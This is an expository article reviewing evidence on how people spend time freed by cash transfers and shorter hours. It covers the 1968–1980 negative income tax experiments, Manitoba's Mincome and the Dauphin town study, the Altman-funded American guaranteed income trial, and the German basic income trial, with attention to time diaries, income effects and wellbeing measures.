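# What people do with freed time: evidence from cash transfers, windfalls and shorter workweeks

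## How freed time is created and measured

Freed time means the hours people no longer spend in paid work because they received a cash transfer or windfall, or because their employer or government shortened the working week. Researchers have studied it since the late 1960s, at first by giving people money and observing what they did, and more recently by following companies that moved to a four-day week. They want to know how people spent the hours and whether they felt better or found their days more meaningful.

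In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that, barring major wars and a large rise in population, living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. People would then have enough, and could turn their energies to something other than making a living. His famous fifteen-hour week was a proposal for sharing out whatever work remained, not an estimate of how much work the economy would still need. He thought most people would be unhappy with no work, but that "three hours a day is quite enough to satisfy the old Adam".

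Keynes worried more about what would come next, when people free of economic need would have to learn to fill their leisure well. He wrote that he looked ahead to this problem with dread. His evidence was thin, resting on his impressions of two unusual groups. He thought most of the rich of his day had failed at this, and that well-off wives whose money had taken away their household tasks had found nothing more amusing to do. His forecast about working hours has also held up poorly, at least in the United States. Ramey and Francis, in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, found that the working hours of prime-age Americans hardly changed over 106 years, because women's paid hours rose as men's fell. Leisure per person grew by only four or five hours a week.

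Sam Altman returned to the question in 2016 by offering to fund a study. Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and expected technology to eliminate traditional jobs while creating enormous wealth. In *Basic Income*, Altman (2016) asked whether people with enough to live on would sit around playing video games or create new things, and whether they would be happy and fulfilled. But Altman also told a reporter, in Business Insider's *The inside story of one man's mission*, that nobody should pass moral judgment on how people spend their time, and that they should be free to play video games all day. The two positions are in slight tension, since the first question matters only if some uses of time are better than others, a point on which theories of a good life disagree. A few months later, Altman (2016) announced in *Moving Forward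 on Basic Income* that the project had hired a research director, Elizabeth Rhodes.

### Money or shorter hours

People can gain free time through extra money or through shorter hours at the same pay. A guaranteed income gives a selected group regular cash with no conditions, usually for a fixed period. A basic income would go to everyone for life, so a trial can only provide a guaranteed income, even when its founders are interested in a basic income. In either case, recipients may work less, or they may work just as much and spend the cash. A cut in hours applies to everyone in a workplace, whether or not they would have chosen it.

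Studies of cash payments show how much people want time when they could have more goods instead. But recipients end up with extra money and perhaps extra time, so if they are happier, it is hard to tell which one is responsible. A four-day week on full pay keeps weekly income the same, so extra income can't explain the results. But it doesn't show how many people would have given up pay for the day off, and it also changes the job, since the same staff may have to fit their work into fewer hours.

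Economists split people's response to money into an income effect and a substitution effect. Suppose someone who earns $20 an hour starts to receive $200 a week with no conditions. An extra hour of work still pays $20, so if they now work less, it is because they are richer and can afford to. This is the income effect. Now suppose the payment shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar they earn, as it might under a negative income tax (a guaranteed minimum that falls at a set rate as earnings rise). An extra hour of work now adds only $10 to their income, and this lower reward gives them a second reason to work less, the substitution effect.

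A pay rise has opposing effects on how much people work because it makes them richer but also increases the wages they lose by taking an hour off. A century of economic growth has consisted largely of pay rises, so Keynes's forecast could fail even if people like leisure as much as he supposed. Unconditional cash doesn't change hourly pay, so researchers value it as a fairly clean test of the income effect.

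The standard way to report that test is the marginal propensity to earn, the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that grew out of Altman's project, in which American recipients got $1,000 a month for three years and the comparison group got $50, a difference of $11,400 a year. Recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, or about 16 cents less for each extra dollar they received.

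The figure depends on whose earnings are counted and how savings are treated. Counting the whole household instead of only the recipient raises it to 28 cents, because partners cut back on work too. Money saved for later has not yet paid for any time off, so if recipients had saved $5,000 over the three years, the individual figure would be about 18 cents. The treatment of savings also complicates comparison with lottery winners, whose households earn about 50 cents less per extra dollar, according to *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024). Lottery researchers generally assume that winners spread a prize over the rest of their lives, so they divide the drop in earnings by a small yearly share of the prize. The recipients of monthly cash seem to have spent nearly all of it as it came.

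An average fall in hours can also mean slightly shorter weeks for many people or no job at all for a few, which are very different experiences. In the same trial, recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, counting people without jobs as working zero hours. The comparison group averaged 30.3 hours on that basis, with 74% in work, or about 41 hours per worker. The 1.3-hour drop could therefore mean that every worker worked about an hour and three-quarters less each week, or that about three people in every hundred had no job when they would otherwise have had a 41-hour one. Vivalt and colleagues concluded that the second was closer to the truth. Many low-paid jobs have fixed hours, and at the start of the trial 44% of those in work said they would prefer more hours or fewer.

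### Recording where the time went

Researchers measure how people use time mainly through recall questions, such as how many hours a person usually works in a week, and time diaries, in which a person goes through one whole day in order and reports every activity. The American Time Use Survey, the US government's national diary study, covers the 24 hours from 4am to 4am. Interviewers have collected it by telephone since 2003, according to NORC, a research organisation that tested an online version. People filling in a diary have to remember only one day, and the entries must add up to 24 hours, so anyone who overstates their working time has to understate something else.

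The size and direction of the gap between the two methods depend on the question. Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, compared them for the same American workers. When interviewers in the diary survey asked about usual hours, people's answers were 3.7 hours a week above their diaries. When interviewers on the government's main labour survey asked about hours actually worked in one particular week, the answers were 0.9 hours below the diaries for such weeks. Sleep shows a larger gap in the other direction. Kaplan, Kopp and Phipps (2016), in *Contrasting Stylized Questions of Sleep with Diary Measures*, report about 1.7 hours more sleep in diaries than in answers to recall questions.

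Such errors may do less harm in a trial, because if recipients and the comparison group overstate their hours by the same amount, the difference between them is unaffected. Vivalt and colleagues could check this because their participants kept diaries on a phone app, in 15-minute steps, as well as answering recall questions. Work fell by 1.4 hours a week according to the diaries, 1.3 according to questions about each job, and 1.5 according to general questions about time use.

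If people overstated long weeks by more than short ones, recall questions would exaggerate a cut from 40 hours to 32. Some researchers have argued that they do, because the longer the week people report, the further it exceeds the hours in their diary. Frazis and Stewart found the same pattern but dispute the inference. The reported figure includes the error, so people who happen to overstate their hours are overrepresented among those reporting long weeks. The pattern would therefore appear even if people who really work long hours reported them as accurately as anyone else.

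Researchers then sort the diary entries into categories: paid work, home production (unpaid work for one's own household, such as cooking and repairs), care, leisure, sleep, study and so on. How they do this can halve a finding. Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, concluded that between 1965 and 2003 American men gained six to nine hours of leisure a week and women four to eight. Ramey (2007), in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, rechecked the diaries and found that meals and breaks at work were counted as work in 1965, but nearly all were counted as eating and drinking in 2003. Americans had spent about 2.3 hours a week on those breaks in 1965. Paid work therefore appeared to fall by 4.5 hours a week over the period, but it fell by only 2.2 when breaks were left out throughout. After this and some other corrections, Ramey put the weekly gain in leisure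 at one to four hours for men and three to five for women.

Some of those other corrections concern judgment more than consistency, such as whether gardening or looking after a toddler counts as leisure. Ramey offers two tests. The first, from the economist Margaret Reid, is whether you could pay somebody else to do the activity for you. If so, it is home production. The second is how much people enjoy the activity, which Ramey measures with a 1985 survey in which Americans rated activities from 0 to 10. Playing with children scored 8.8 and television 7.8, but basic child care scored only 6.4 and laundry 4.8. Paid work scored 7, above nearly all housework. On this scale, moving an hour from a job to laundry reduces enjoyment, while moving it to television increases enjoyment slightly. But these scores are averages, and the hours people choose to give up are probably not their average hours.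 The last hour of a long shift may rate well below 7.

Diarists also sometimes do two things at once. Vivalt and colleagues give the example of someone who cooks from 6:00 to 6:30 with the television on, then keeps watching until 7:00. They split the overlap equally, counting 15 minutes as home production and 45 as leisure. Counting both activities in full would give 30 and 60 minutes, a total of 90 minutes for one hour. The choice of method made little difference to the results of their trial.

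### Mood, life satisfaction and purpose

Keynes worried less that people with free time would be in a bad mood than that their days would have no point. Surveys can measure mood and purpose separately. In its guidelines for national statistics, the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes three measures of well-being. Life satisfaction is a considered rating of one's life as a whole, typically from 0 to 10. Mood, or affect, is how someone feels at the moment or has felt lately; one common scale asks about good and bad feelings and subtracts the bad score from the good. Purpose is the sense that what one does is worthwhile. Some studies also measure autonomy, the sense of being in control of one's own choices and time.

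Life satisfaction, daily mood and sense of purpose can move separately. Someone who leaves a tiring job may be more cheerful on most days but feel less sense of purpose. Purpose is the measure closest to Keynes's worry, but it has the patchiest data. An OECD review found that 89% of member countries collect life satisfaction in official statistics, while fewer ask whether people feel that the things they do are worthwhile.

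Because the scales differ, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit equal to the typical spread of people's answers. If life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale has an SD of 2 points, an effect of 0.25 SD is half a point. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average recipient would be at about the 60th percentile of the comparison group, and a randomly chosen recipient would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen member of that group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. That is a real difference, but too small to notice by meeting people one at a time. The same average effect could mean that everyone gained half a point, or that one person in eight gained four points and the rest didn't change. Its size in SD also depends on how much answers vary in the sample, so the same half point would be 0.33 SD in a group with an SD of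 1.5.

### Compared with whom?

All of these measures need a comparison, and comparing the same people before and after the money arrived can be badly misleading. In the trial by Vivalt and colleagues, recipients worked about 22 hours a week at the start and about 29 during the payments, while the comparison group went from 22 hours to 30. Enrolment ran from late 2019 into the first year of the pandemic, and low-paid workers' wages rose quickly afterwards. Recipients' hours rose slightly less than the comparison group's, but a before-and-after comparison of recipients alone would suggest that the payments made people work more.

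Randomisation makes the comparison group trustworthy. Because a draw decides who gets the larger payment, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and a pandemic or a hiring boom affects both. Researchers report a margin of error to account for those chance differences. Here the measured gap is 1.3 hours, but the true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about two and a half hours. Randomisation also cannot show what would happen if everyone in a city got the money and employers had to adjust, or if recipients knew that the payments would never stop.

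Lotteries distribute money at random among people who bought tickets, though Vivalt and colleagues point out that players may be better off and more willing to take risks than the people a public programme would reach. Shorter working weeks are harder to study this way because a company that drops Fridays usually does so for everybody. Researchers then have to compare its staff with those at other companies, or with the same staff before the change. Companies that volunteer for a trial are also likely to have managers who already expect shorter hours to work, so even a comparison with other companies can overstate the benefits.

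## The negative income tax experiments of 1968 to 1980

The first large randomised trials in social science tested a negative income tax. The American government paid for four of them between 1968 and 1980, and Canada added a fifth, called Mincome. According to Levine, Watts and colleagues in *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments*, the main political obstacle was a widespread belief that the tax would destroy the incentive to work. The experimenters expected working hours to fall and wanted to know by how much.

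The payment follows a simple formula:

payment = guarantee − (tax rate × earnings)

Calnitsky and Latner's *Basic Income in a Small Town* gives the payment schedule for a family of four in Dauphin, a Manitoba town that took part in Mincome. A family with no earnings received a guarantee of $19,500 in 2014 Canadian dollars. A 50% tax rate reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so a family that earned $6,000 received $16,500, for a total income of $22,500. The payment reached zero at earnings of $39,000.

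The guarantee discourages work through the income effect, and the tax through the substitution effect. A lower tax rate weakens the substitution effect but makes the scheme more expensive, because payments then reach better-off families. With the same guarantee and a 30% rate, a family would receive payments until it earned $65,000.

The experimenters tried many combinations. The American rows below come from *The Work Response*, Burtless's 1986 survey of the evidence, except for the years of the rural and Seattle–Denver trials. Those years and the Mincome row come from Widerquist's *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s*. American guarantees are percentages of the official poverty line.

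| Experiment | Years | Families enrolled | Guarantee | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,357, all couples | 50–125% | 30–70% |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1970–72 | 809, mostly couples | 50–100% | 30–70% |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,780, all Black, 59% single mothers | about 75% or 100% | 40% or 60% |
| Seattle and Denver (SIME/DIME) | 1970–76, a few to 1980 | 4,800, 39% single mothers | 92–135% | 50% or 70%, or starting at 70–80% and falling as income rose |
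| Manitoba (Mincome) | 1975–78 | 1,300 | C$3,800–5,800 a year | 35–75% |

Families in the comparison groups could still claim ordinary welfare, which was often substantial for American single mothers. For these mothers, the trials therefore measured the effect of a more generous scheme, not of going from nothing to a guaranteed income.

### How far hours fell

Recipients worked less than the comparison group in nearly every trial, but the size of the reduction varied widely. The table gives the change in hours per year, with percentages in brackets. The Mincome figures come from Winnipeg, where the researchers spread recipients across the city.

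| Experiment | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | −21 (−1%) | −56 (−25%) | none enrolled |
| Rural | −56 (−3%) | −178 (−28%) | no estimate |
| Gary | −114 (−7%) | +14 (+5%) | −112 (−30%) |
| Seattle–Denver | −164 (−9%) | −128 (−18%) | −144 (−14%) |
| Average of the four, weighted by sample | −119 (−7%) | −93 (−17%) | −133 (−17%) |
| Mincome, Winnipeg | −17 (−1%) | −15 (−3%) | −133 (−17%) |

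The 119-hour reduction for husbands equals about three full-time weeks a year. The percentage reductions for wives are large partly because wives did little paid work to begin with. Wives in the New Jersey comparison group averaged only about 230 hours of paid work a year, so a cut of about an hour a week was a quarter of their hours.

Analysts disagreed about the same data. Widerquist collected estimates of the reduction in work that ranged from 0.5% to 9% for husbands and from zero to 27% for wives. Most estimates for single mothers were between 15% and 30%. One analysis of Spanish-speaking wives in New Jersey found a 55% reduction, but Moffitt, in *The negative income tax*, thought this might be a statistical fluke. The best-supported figures come from Seattle and Denver, which had the largest sample and the most generous plans.

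Evidence about young people is less direct. Levine and colleagues report that families cut their total working hours by about 13%, from an initial 35 hours a week. The main, second and third earners each accounted for a third of the cut, or about an hour and a half a week. In most families the third earner was presumably a teenage or grown-up child. An hour and a half is a much larger share of a teenager's part-time job than of a main earner's week.

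Few people shortened their working week. In Gary and in Seattle–Denver, most of the fall in hours worked came from people spending longer between jobs, and those who stayed in work kept nearly the same hours. Moffitt concluded that a small number of men had responded strongly while most had not responded at all. Vivalt and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their recent trial. In New Jersey, though, some men gave up overtime. The economist Harold Watts, who helped run that trial, remembered people going from 65 hours a week to 60. He could not recall anyone who took the grant, left work and "sat on the porch and whittled for three years".

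### The guarantee and the tax

Burtless averaged existing estimates from all four American experiments, giving more weight to larger samples. For married men, extra income worth 10% of earnings reduced hours worked by about 1.1%. A 10% cut in the reward for an extra hour, with income held constant, reduced hours by about 0.9%.

Suppose a man is the only earner in a family on the Dauphin schedule and earns $24,000. The $7,500 payment equals 31% of his earnings, so by these estimates he would work about 3.6% less. The 50% tax halves what he keeps from an extra hour's pay, which would reduce his work by another 4.5%. In total he would work about 8% less, with a little under half of the reduction due to the income effect. The income estimate also implies that he would earn about 11 cents less for each extra dollar he received, compared with 16 cents in the trial by Vivalt and colleagues.

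The split between the effects of the guarantee and the tax looks different for women. Moffitt calculated that raising the guarantee by $20 a week, in 1977 dollars, reduced single mothers' work by 1.8 hours a week. Raising their tax rate by ten percentage points increased it by half an hour, apparently because they worked more to make up the lost income. He estimated that wives worked 1.2 fewer hours a week after the same tax increase and 0.8 fewer after the same increase in the guarantee. So nearly all of the fall in single mothers' hours seems to be an income effect, while the tax probably accounts for at least half of the fall for wives.

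These divisions are much less certain than the total falls in work. The experimenters placed more of the poorer families on the less generous plans to stretch the budget, so comparing two plans partly means comparing different kinds of family. In Seattle–Denver, which had the largest sample, families on higher guarantees cut their work more, but differences in the tax rate had no clear effect.

### What people did outside work

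Some recipients may have used the money to be choosier about their next job. Steel companies in Gary laid off many workers early in the experiment, and as hiring recovered, people in the comparison group went back to work faster than recipients did. Moffitt thought recipients were probably treating the payments as unemployment insurance. If they were searching for better jobs, the search did not raise their earnings during the experiment. Levine and colleagues report that other recipients studied more, with teenagers in New Jersey staying in school longer and more adults in Seattle–Denver taking up further education.

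*Life after Work* (2019) examines the question for Mincome through the reasons people gave for being out of work. Payments led more people, especially women, to cite care and education, and moderately more to cite self-employment. The share who simply said they did not want to work grew relatively strongly among both men and women. Dissatisfaction with the job or its conditions was the reason that grew most, and health was the only one that became less common.

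In August 1976, a survey in Dauphin asked 322 adults to explain in their own words why they had joined Mincome. Calnitsky and Latner sorted the answers and found that only 35 people, or 11%, mentioned anything that suggested less paid work. Of these, twelve couldn't find a job, eight were ill, disabled or elderly, eight wanted to care for family and seven wanted to study. One 31-year-old woman planned to spend a year at home with her children and still had two years of university to finish. Nobody described a life of leisure, though Calnitsky and Latner accept that people may hide reasons that make them look bad. The answers also depend on the question. People asked why they joined a scheme will mostly talk about money, while people asked why they have no job may well say that they disliked the last one.

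Neither source records how people spent their time. Someone who left a job to look after a parent may spend three hours a day on that care or twelve, and the answer "did not want to work" does not show what a person did instead. Stated reasons also depend on what people feel able to say. Mincome recipients did not have to show that they were unfit for work, so some of the fall in health reasons could reflect franker answers rather than better health.

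### A whole town

In most of the trials, recipients lived among neighbours who got nothing. Dauphin, with just under 9,000 people, was the exception because every resident could apply. Between 18% and 20% of residents received payments at some point, which mostly reflects how many had incomes low enough to qualify.

Calnitsky and Latner compared three groups of households before and during the payments, counting a household as in the labour market in any month when it had wages. The share fell from 75.3% to 60.6% in Dauphin. Among recipients scattered across other Manitoba towns, on the same guarantee and tax rate, it fell from 78.0% to 66.4%. Among households with no payments it fell from 79.0% to 75.7%. Dauphin's drop was therefore 11.3 percentage points larger than that of the unpaid households, and 3.1 points larger than that of the scattered recipients. Calnitsky and Latner attribute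 the 3.1 points to the community. (These falls are not comparable with the percentages above, which concern hours.)

Neighbours' choices might matter because leaving a job carries less stigma if people nearby are doing the same, and time off is worth more if friends have it too. People also copy each other, and one young married man said he had joined because "everybody else was". In the survey, 93% of recipients said they had never felt embarrassed around people who were not on Mincome. But if enough people in one town cut their hours, firms may have to raise wages, which draws some of them back, and other residents who want more work may find it more easily.

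However, the evidence for a community effect of that size is weak. The scattered group had only 45 households, so 3.1 points is less than one and a half households. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the published margin of error seems to treat each month of a household's record as a separate observation. A household without wages in March is likely to have none in April, so the real uncertainty is much larger.

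The Dauphin households were also older than the unpaid ones: 39% were headed by someone over 50, against 13%. Older workers were closer to retirement and might have left work faster anyway. The Dauphin families had also chosen to join, some because they had just lost work, including a 58-year-old woman whose employer was closing. This would make the payments seem to discourage work more than they did. Still, the overall fall of 11.3 points is large enough that the payments probably caused some of it. The fall was largest among young households (18.6 points) and single-headed ones (16.2), against 7.4 for couples.

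### Dropouts, unreported earnings and short trials

Many families left the experiments before they ended. By Widerquist's count, New Jersey lost 19% of its sample, the rural trial 10% and Gary 46%. Families who earned too much to receive a payment had little reason to keep sending in monthly income reports, so the families who stayed may have been the ones working less. In Seattle–Denver, reanalyses that allowed for dropouts still showed a fall in work.

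Unreported earnings biased the results more. Recipients got larger payments if they reported lower earnings, an incentive the comparison group didn't have. Researchers later checked the survey answers in Gary and Seattle–Denver against employers' records for unemployment insurance. In Gary, the records showed no fall in earnings, and Moffitt estimated that single mothers' hours fell by about 9%, not 28%. In Seattle–Denver, the records showed almost no fall in wives' earnings, but the survey results for husbands and single mothers were only slightly exaggerated. Some of these women therefore gained much less free time than the surveys suggested.

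The length of the trials could bias the results either way. A three-year guarantee adds less to people's wealth than a permanent one, so they should respond less. But people also lose less income than usual by taking time off during the trial, which gives them a reason to take more of it then. Watts compared this to shoppers stocking up on laundry soap during a sale.

The Seattle–Denver experiment can be used to test whether the length of a plan mattered, because researchers enrolled about 70% of families for three years and most of the rest for five. Husbands on the three-year plan worked about 7% fewer hours in the second year, while those on the five-year plan worked 13% fewer in the third and fourth years. The reduction reached 27% for wives on the five-year plan, against about 14% on the three-year plan, and 32% for single mothers, against 13%. Husbands took 2.4 years to show 90% of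 their full response, and single mothers took 4.5 years, longer than most of the trials lasted. Burtless concluded that the experiments probably understated the effect of a permanent scheme with a high guarantee and a low tax rate, but was less sure about one with a low guarantee and a high tax rate. The tax reduced the pay people lost by working less, and knowing this was temporary seems to have made people on three-year plans more sensitive to it.

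About 150 Denver families were told midway through the experiment that their payments would last for 20 years, but the government cancelled the arrangement in 1980. These families behaved much like the others, though the result is poor evidence of how people would respond to a lifetime income, because the group was small and its payments ended early.

Four decades later, Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, traced the Seattle–Denver families through American social security records. Without participants' names, they matched patterns of children's birthdays and found about half of the people in families with at least two children. Recipients and the comparison group earned similar amounts in the two years after the three-year payments ended, but over the following decades former recipients earned about $1,800 a year less in 2013 dollars, or 7% of average earnings.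 Most of the gap opened between the ages of 50 and 60. Recipients were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, but not significantly more likely to receive them, which suggests that more of them wanted to stop work early. The study found no significant effect on their children's earnings.

By this estimate, recipients lost about $3 of lifetime earnings for every extra dollar they got in benefits. They could hardly have financed that much time off by saving the payments. Price and Song also consider two other explanations, that time out of work lowered people's later wages or that people got used to having more leisure, but cannot tell which explanation is right. Chance may have played a part, since the margin of error runs from about $160 to $3,400 a year. Recipients in Seattle had earned less than the comparison group before the experiment began. Price and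 Song adjusted for this, and got similar though less precise results from Denver alone.

### How Congress and the press read the results

In 1970 Congress was debating President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, which resembled a negative income tax, and the administration pressed the New Jersey team for early results. These results showed a modest fall in work, and the plan's opponents dismissed them as premature.

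The Seattle–Denver results came out in the late 1970s, during hearings on President Carter's welfare plan. The researchers were pleased that the fall in work was small enough to make a scheme affordable, but newspapers treated any fall as a failure. Widerquist quotes a United Press International report that "adults might abandon efforts to find work", though people had mostly taken longer to find their next job. The trials also exaggerated the national effect because they enrolled mostly people near the poverty line, for whom the payments mattered most. One simulation put the national fall in work at 1.6%, about a third of the 4.5% in Gary.

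Critics had a reasonable argument about cost. Burtless calculated that two-parent families in Seattle–Denver received $2,700 a year more in payments than the comparison group, in 1985 dollars, but earned almost $1,800 less. Taxpayers had therefore spent about $3 for every $1 increase in a family's income. Families had earned some of the missing income but not reported it, so they were better off than this calculation suggests. The calculation also places no value on the time they gained by working less. Watts pointed out that a family who spent the whole payment on time off would be better off in its own view and just as poor. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the aim is to raise incomes or to widen people's choices.

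A finding about marriage did more political harm. An early analysis of Seattle–Denver suggested that both Black and white couples receiving payments were over 50% more likely to split up. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had backed Nixon's plan, withdrew his support for a guaranteed income and wrote that "seemingly it is calamitous". The result was odd because the effect was largest among couples on the lowest guarantee, who had the least money to set up separate homes. In *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's proceedings of a 1986 conference, researchers who reworked the data reported no consistent support for large increases in break-ups. A later reanalysis reached a similar conclusion, but the original analysts contested it. Even if the effect was real, the most likely explanation is that some women could now afford to leave, which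 is not obviously a harm.

Canada ended Mincome without an official report, and as many as 1,800 boxes of files went unexamined until 2009, when the economist Evelyn Forget got a grant to start opening them. Forget also found in provincial health and education records that people in Dauphin went to hospital less than similar Manitobans during the payment years, especially for mental health problems and accidents. The records also showed her that more of the town's teenagers enrolled in high school.

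## The German basic income trial

A German trial that ran from 2021 to 2024 paid people who lived alone, 94% of whom were working at the start. They kept working and reported gains in mental health, life satisfaction and purpose that outlasted the payments. The American trial by Vivalt and colleagues, which ran at almost the same time, paid people whose households averaged three members, and only 58% of them had a job at the start.

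The charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") funded the trial from private donations. It invited applications in August 2020, and 2,048,370 people registered. The organisers limited the trial to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. They left out anyone on long-term unemployment benefits, because the state would have cut those benefits by up to the full amount of the payment. The charity then invited 20,000 eligible people to a first survey, with equal numbers of supporters and opponents of basic income.

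About 9,000 people gave usable answers. The researchers sorted them into blocks of 32 similar people, using 28 characteristics that included income, savings, working hours, political views and wellbeing. They drew two people at random from each of 53 blocks to receive the money, plus one extra person overall, which made 107 recipients and a comparison group of 1,580. With so few recipients, a simple draw could easily have picked an unusual group, and matching made that less likely.

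Recipients got €1,200 a month, tax-free, from June 2021 to May 2024, which raised their incomes by 46% to 110%. They only had to fill in a survey every six months. The comparison group was paid €10 for each of the same surveys, plus a €30 bonus. The study covers 107 recipients. News reports often mention 122, which includes 15 who had agreed to speak to journalists. The researchers left out those 15 because publicity might have affected their answers.

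### Work and job changes

For *Basic income and labor supply* (2025), Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues used social security records for the 99 recipients and 1,278 others who agreed to share them. Employment was almost identical in the two groups. Relative to the comparison group, recipients' share of time in part-time work rose by 3 percentage points and their share in full-time work fell by 5, but chance could plausibly explain both differences. Without adjustment for where each person started, the part-time difference was under 1 point.

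In the surveys, recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, the same as the American estimate. Both German groups worked more than they had at the start, but recipients' hours rose by less. The German estimate is much less precise, and the true effect could be anything from 3.3 hours fewer to 0.6 hours more. The records imply that recipients earned about 10 cents less before tax for each euro they received, against 16 cents per dollar in the American trial, but the German margin of error again includes zero. These results don't show that Germans kept working while Americans did not.

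The records do not show that recipients were more likely to change jobs. On average over the three years, 20.8% of recipients were working for a different employer from the one they had at the start, compared with 24.8% of the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. Bernhard and colleagues had expected the payments to affect job changes but concluded that they did not. However, CP24's *A German experiment gave people a basic monthly income* (2025), a CNN story, reports that recipients were more likely to change jobs. The Basic Income Pilot Project's *Labour*, on the charity's website, also reports that a "significantly higher percentage" of recipients did so, mostly in the first 18 months.

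Employer records would miss someone who changed jobs within the same company or changed employer twice. But recipients also looked for new jobs less. They sent about one application every six months, compared with one and a half in the comparison group, and spent about 20 minutes less a week searching. The website gives no figures for its claim, so the records are the better evidence.

### More time with friends

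In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (2025), Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues asked both groups how many hours a week they spent on various activities. The table averages four surveys taken during the payment period. The last column adjusts for the hours each person reported before the trial, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Activity | Recipients | Comparison group | Difference | Difference after adjusting for the start |
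|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 9.8 | 8.5 | +1.3* | +2.0* |
| Sleep | 49.1 | 47.9 | +1.2 | +2.5* |
| Partner | 13.5 | 11.8 | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Family | 6.8 | 6.1 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Entertainment | 17.8 | 18.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Education | 4.5 | 4.2 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Chores | 7.2 | 7.3 | −0.1 | +1.1* |
| Sport | 3.9 | 3.8 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

Time with friends is the only difference that is significant both with and without the adjustment, so it is the most secure finding. The sleep result is less certain because recipients slept 20 minutes more a night than the comparison group with the adjustment, but half that without it. The increase in chores appears only with the adjustment, and probably reflects a chance difference in how much housework the groups did before the trial. Time spent on entertainment, the category closest to Altman's question about whether people would sit around playing video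 games, did not change.

The charity also states on its website that recipients gained more than five hours a week for social life, sleep and exercise in return for one hour less of paid work. The gains for friends, partner, family, sleep and sport add up to about that figure, but only the 1.3-hour gain with friends is statistically significant.

The extra 1.3 hours with friends could have come out of paid work, if recipients did work 1.3 hours less. But they could also have seen friends more without working less, by including them in things they already did, such as watching a film or eating dinner. The survey would count a film with a friend as both entertainment and time with friends. Seeing friends also costs money, and recipients spent €37 a month more on leisure and €188 more on travel, so the payments may have let some of them take trips with friends that they couldn't afford before.

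Some time may also have come from activities the survey left out. The comparison group reported about 108 hours a week on the eight activities in the table and worked about 40 hours, which leaves 20 hours for commuting, meals, shopping and everything else. Recipients spent less time looking for jobs. They may also have worked closer to home. The average distance to their employer fell by 3.4 km relative to the comparison group, but that estimate is very imprecise.

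These figures come from recall questions, so a recipient who felt less rushed might have overestimated their time with friends. Time diaries would show whether the extra hours were real and what they replaced.

### Wellbeing and purpose

Bohmann and colleagues measured mental health with questions about stress and a standard five-question screening test for depression. During the payments, recipients' mental health improved by 0.31 SD relative to the comparison group. Their life satisfaction improved by 0.43 SD on an index that includes satisfaction with income, sleep and leisure, and by 0.35 SD on a single question about life as a whole. Recipients also scored 0.32 SD higher on autonomy. When the researchers asked recipients at the end to describe the money's effects in their own words, 72% mentioned financial security, 25% mentioned freedom of choice, and 8% said it had made no difference.

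The evidence on people's sense of purpose is weaker. The survey had one question about how meaningful people found their lives, and recipients' answers rose by 0.25 SD relative to the comparison group's. About half of this came from recipients' answers rising and half from the comparison group's falling. But recipients had started 0.13 SD lower by chance. When the researchers compared only the answers people gave during the trial, without adjusting for this starting difference, the gap was 0.12 SD and no longer significant at the usual level.

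The true effect is probably somewhere between these two estimates. The unadjusted estimate is too low because the recipients happened to start lower. The full adjustment assumes that this gap would have lasted, but people who give an unusually low answer once tend to give a more typical one next time. If half of the gap would have closed without the money, the effect on purpose would be a little under 0.2 SD. The other wellbeing results also shrink without the adjustment but remain clear, at 0.24 SD for mental health and 0.34 SD for the life satisfaction index.

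Most effects stayed fairly constant over the three years, with two exceptions. The effect on satisfaction with income fell from 0.68 to 0.35 SD, presumably because people got used to the money. The effect on satisfaction with work rose from close to zero in the first year to 0.12 SD at 18 months and about 0.24 SD in each of the last three surveys. On average over the trial, satisfaction with work fell in both groups, but it fell less among recipients.

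It isn't clear why this took so long. *Welfare for the 21st century*, a 2026 policy brief from Economics for Inclusive Prosperity co-written by one of the trial's researchers, argues that people who can afford to quit are in a better position to demand good conditions. That effect could take time to appear. But when Bernhard and colleagues asked how large a pay cut people would accept before quitting, both groups answered about 11%, so there is little direct evidence that recipients had become more willing to quit.

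Eighteen months after the last payment, recipients still scored 0.36 SD higher than the comparison group on an index combining mental health, purpose and life satisfaction. The difference had been 0.38 SD during the trial. Recipients' advantage in purpose was 0.31 SD, again after full adjustment for the starting gap. By then only 70% of the comparison group were still answering the survey, but those who dropped out during the trial had started with similar scores to those who stayed. The margin of error on the 0.36 SD estimate runs from about 0.15 to 0.57 SD, so a large part of the effect could have faded without showing up in the survey.

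Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the gains lasted because recipients had built better habits, such as sleeping more and seeing friends. The gains may also have lasted because recipients still had some of the money. During the trial, they saved €447 a month more than the comparison group, or about €16,000 over three years, which is more than a year's worth of payments. People with that much in the bank may well feel more secure for 18 months whether or not their habits have changed. Comparing recipients who had spent their savings with those who had not would partly test this, though the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

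### Why the American results were different

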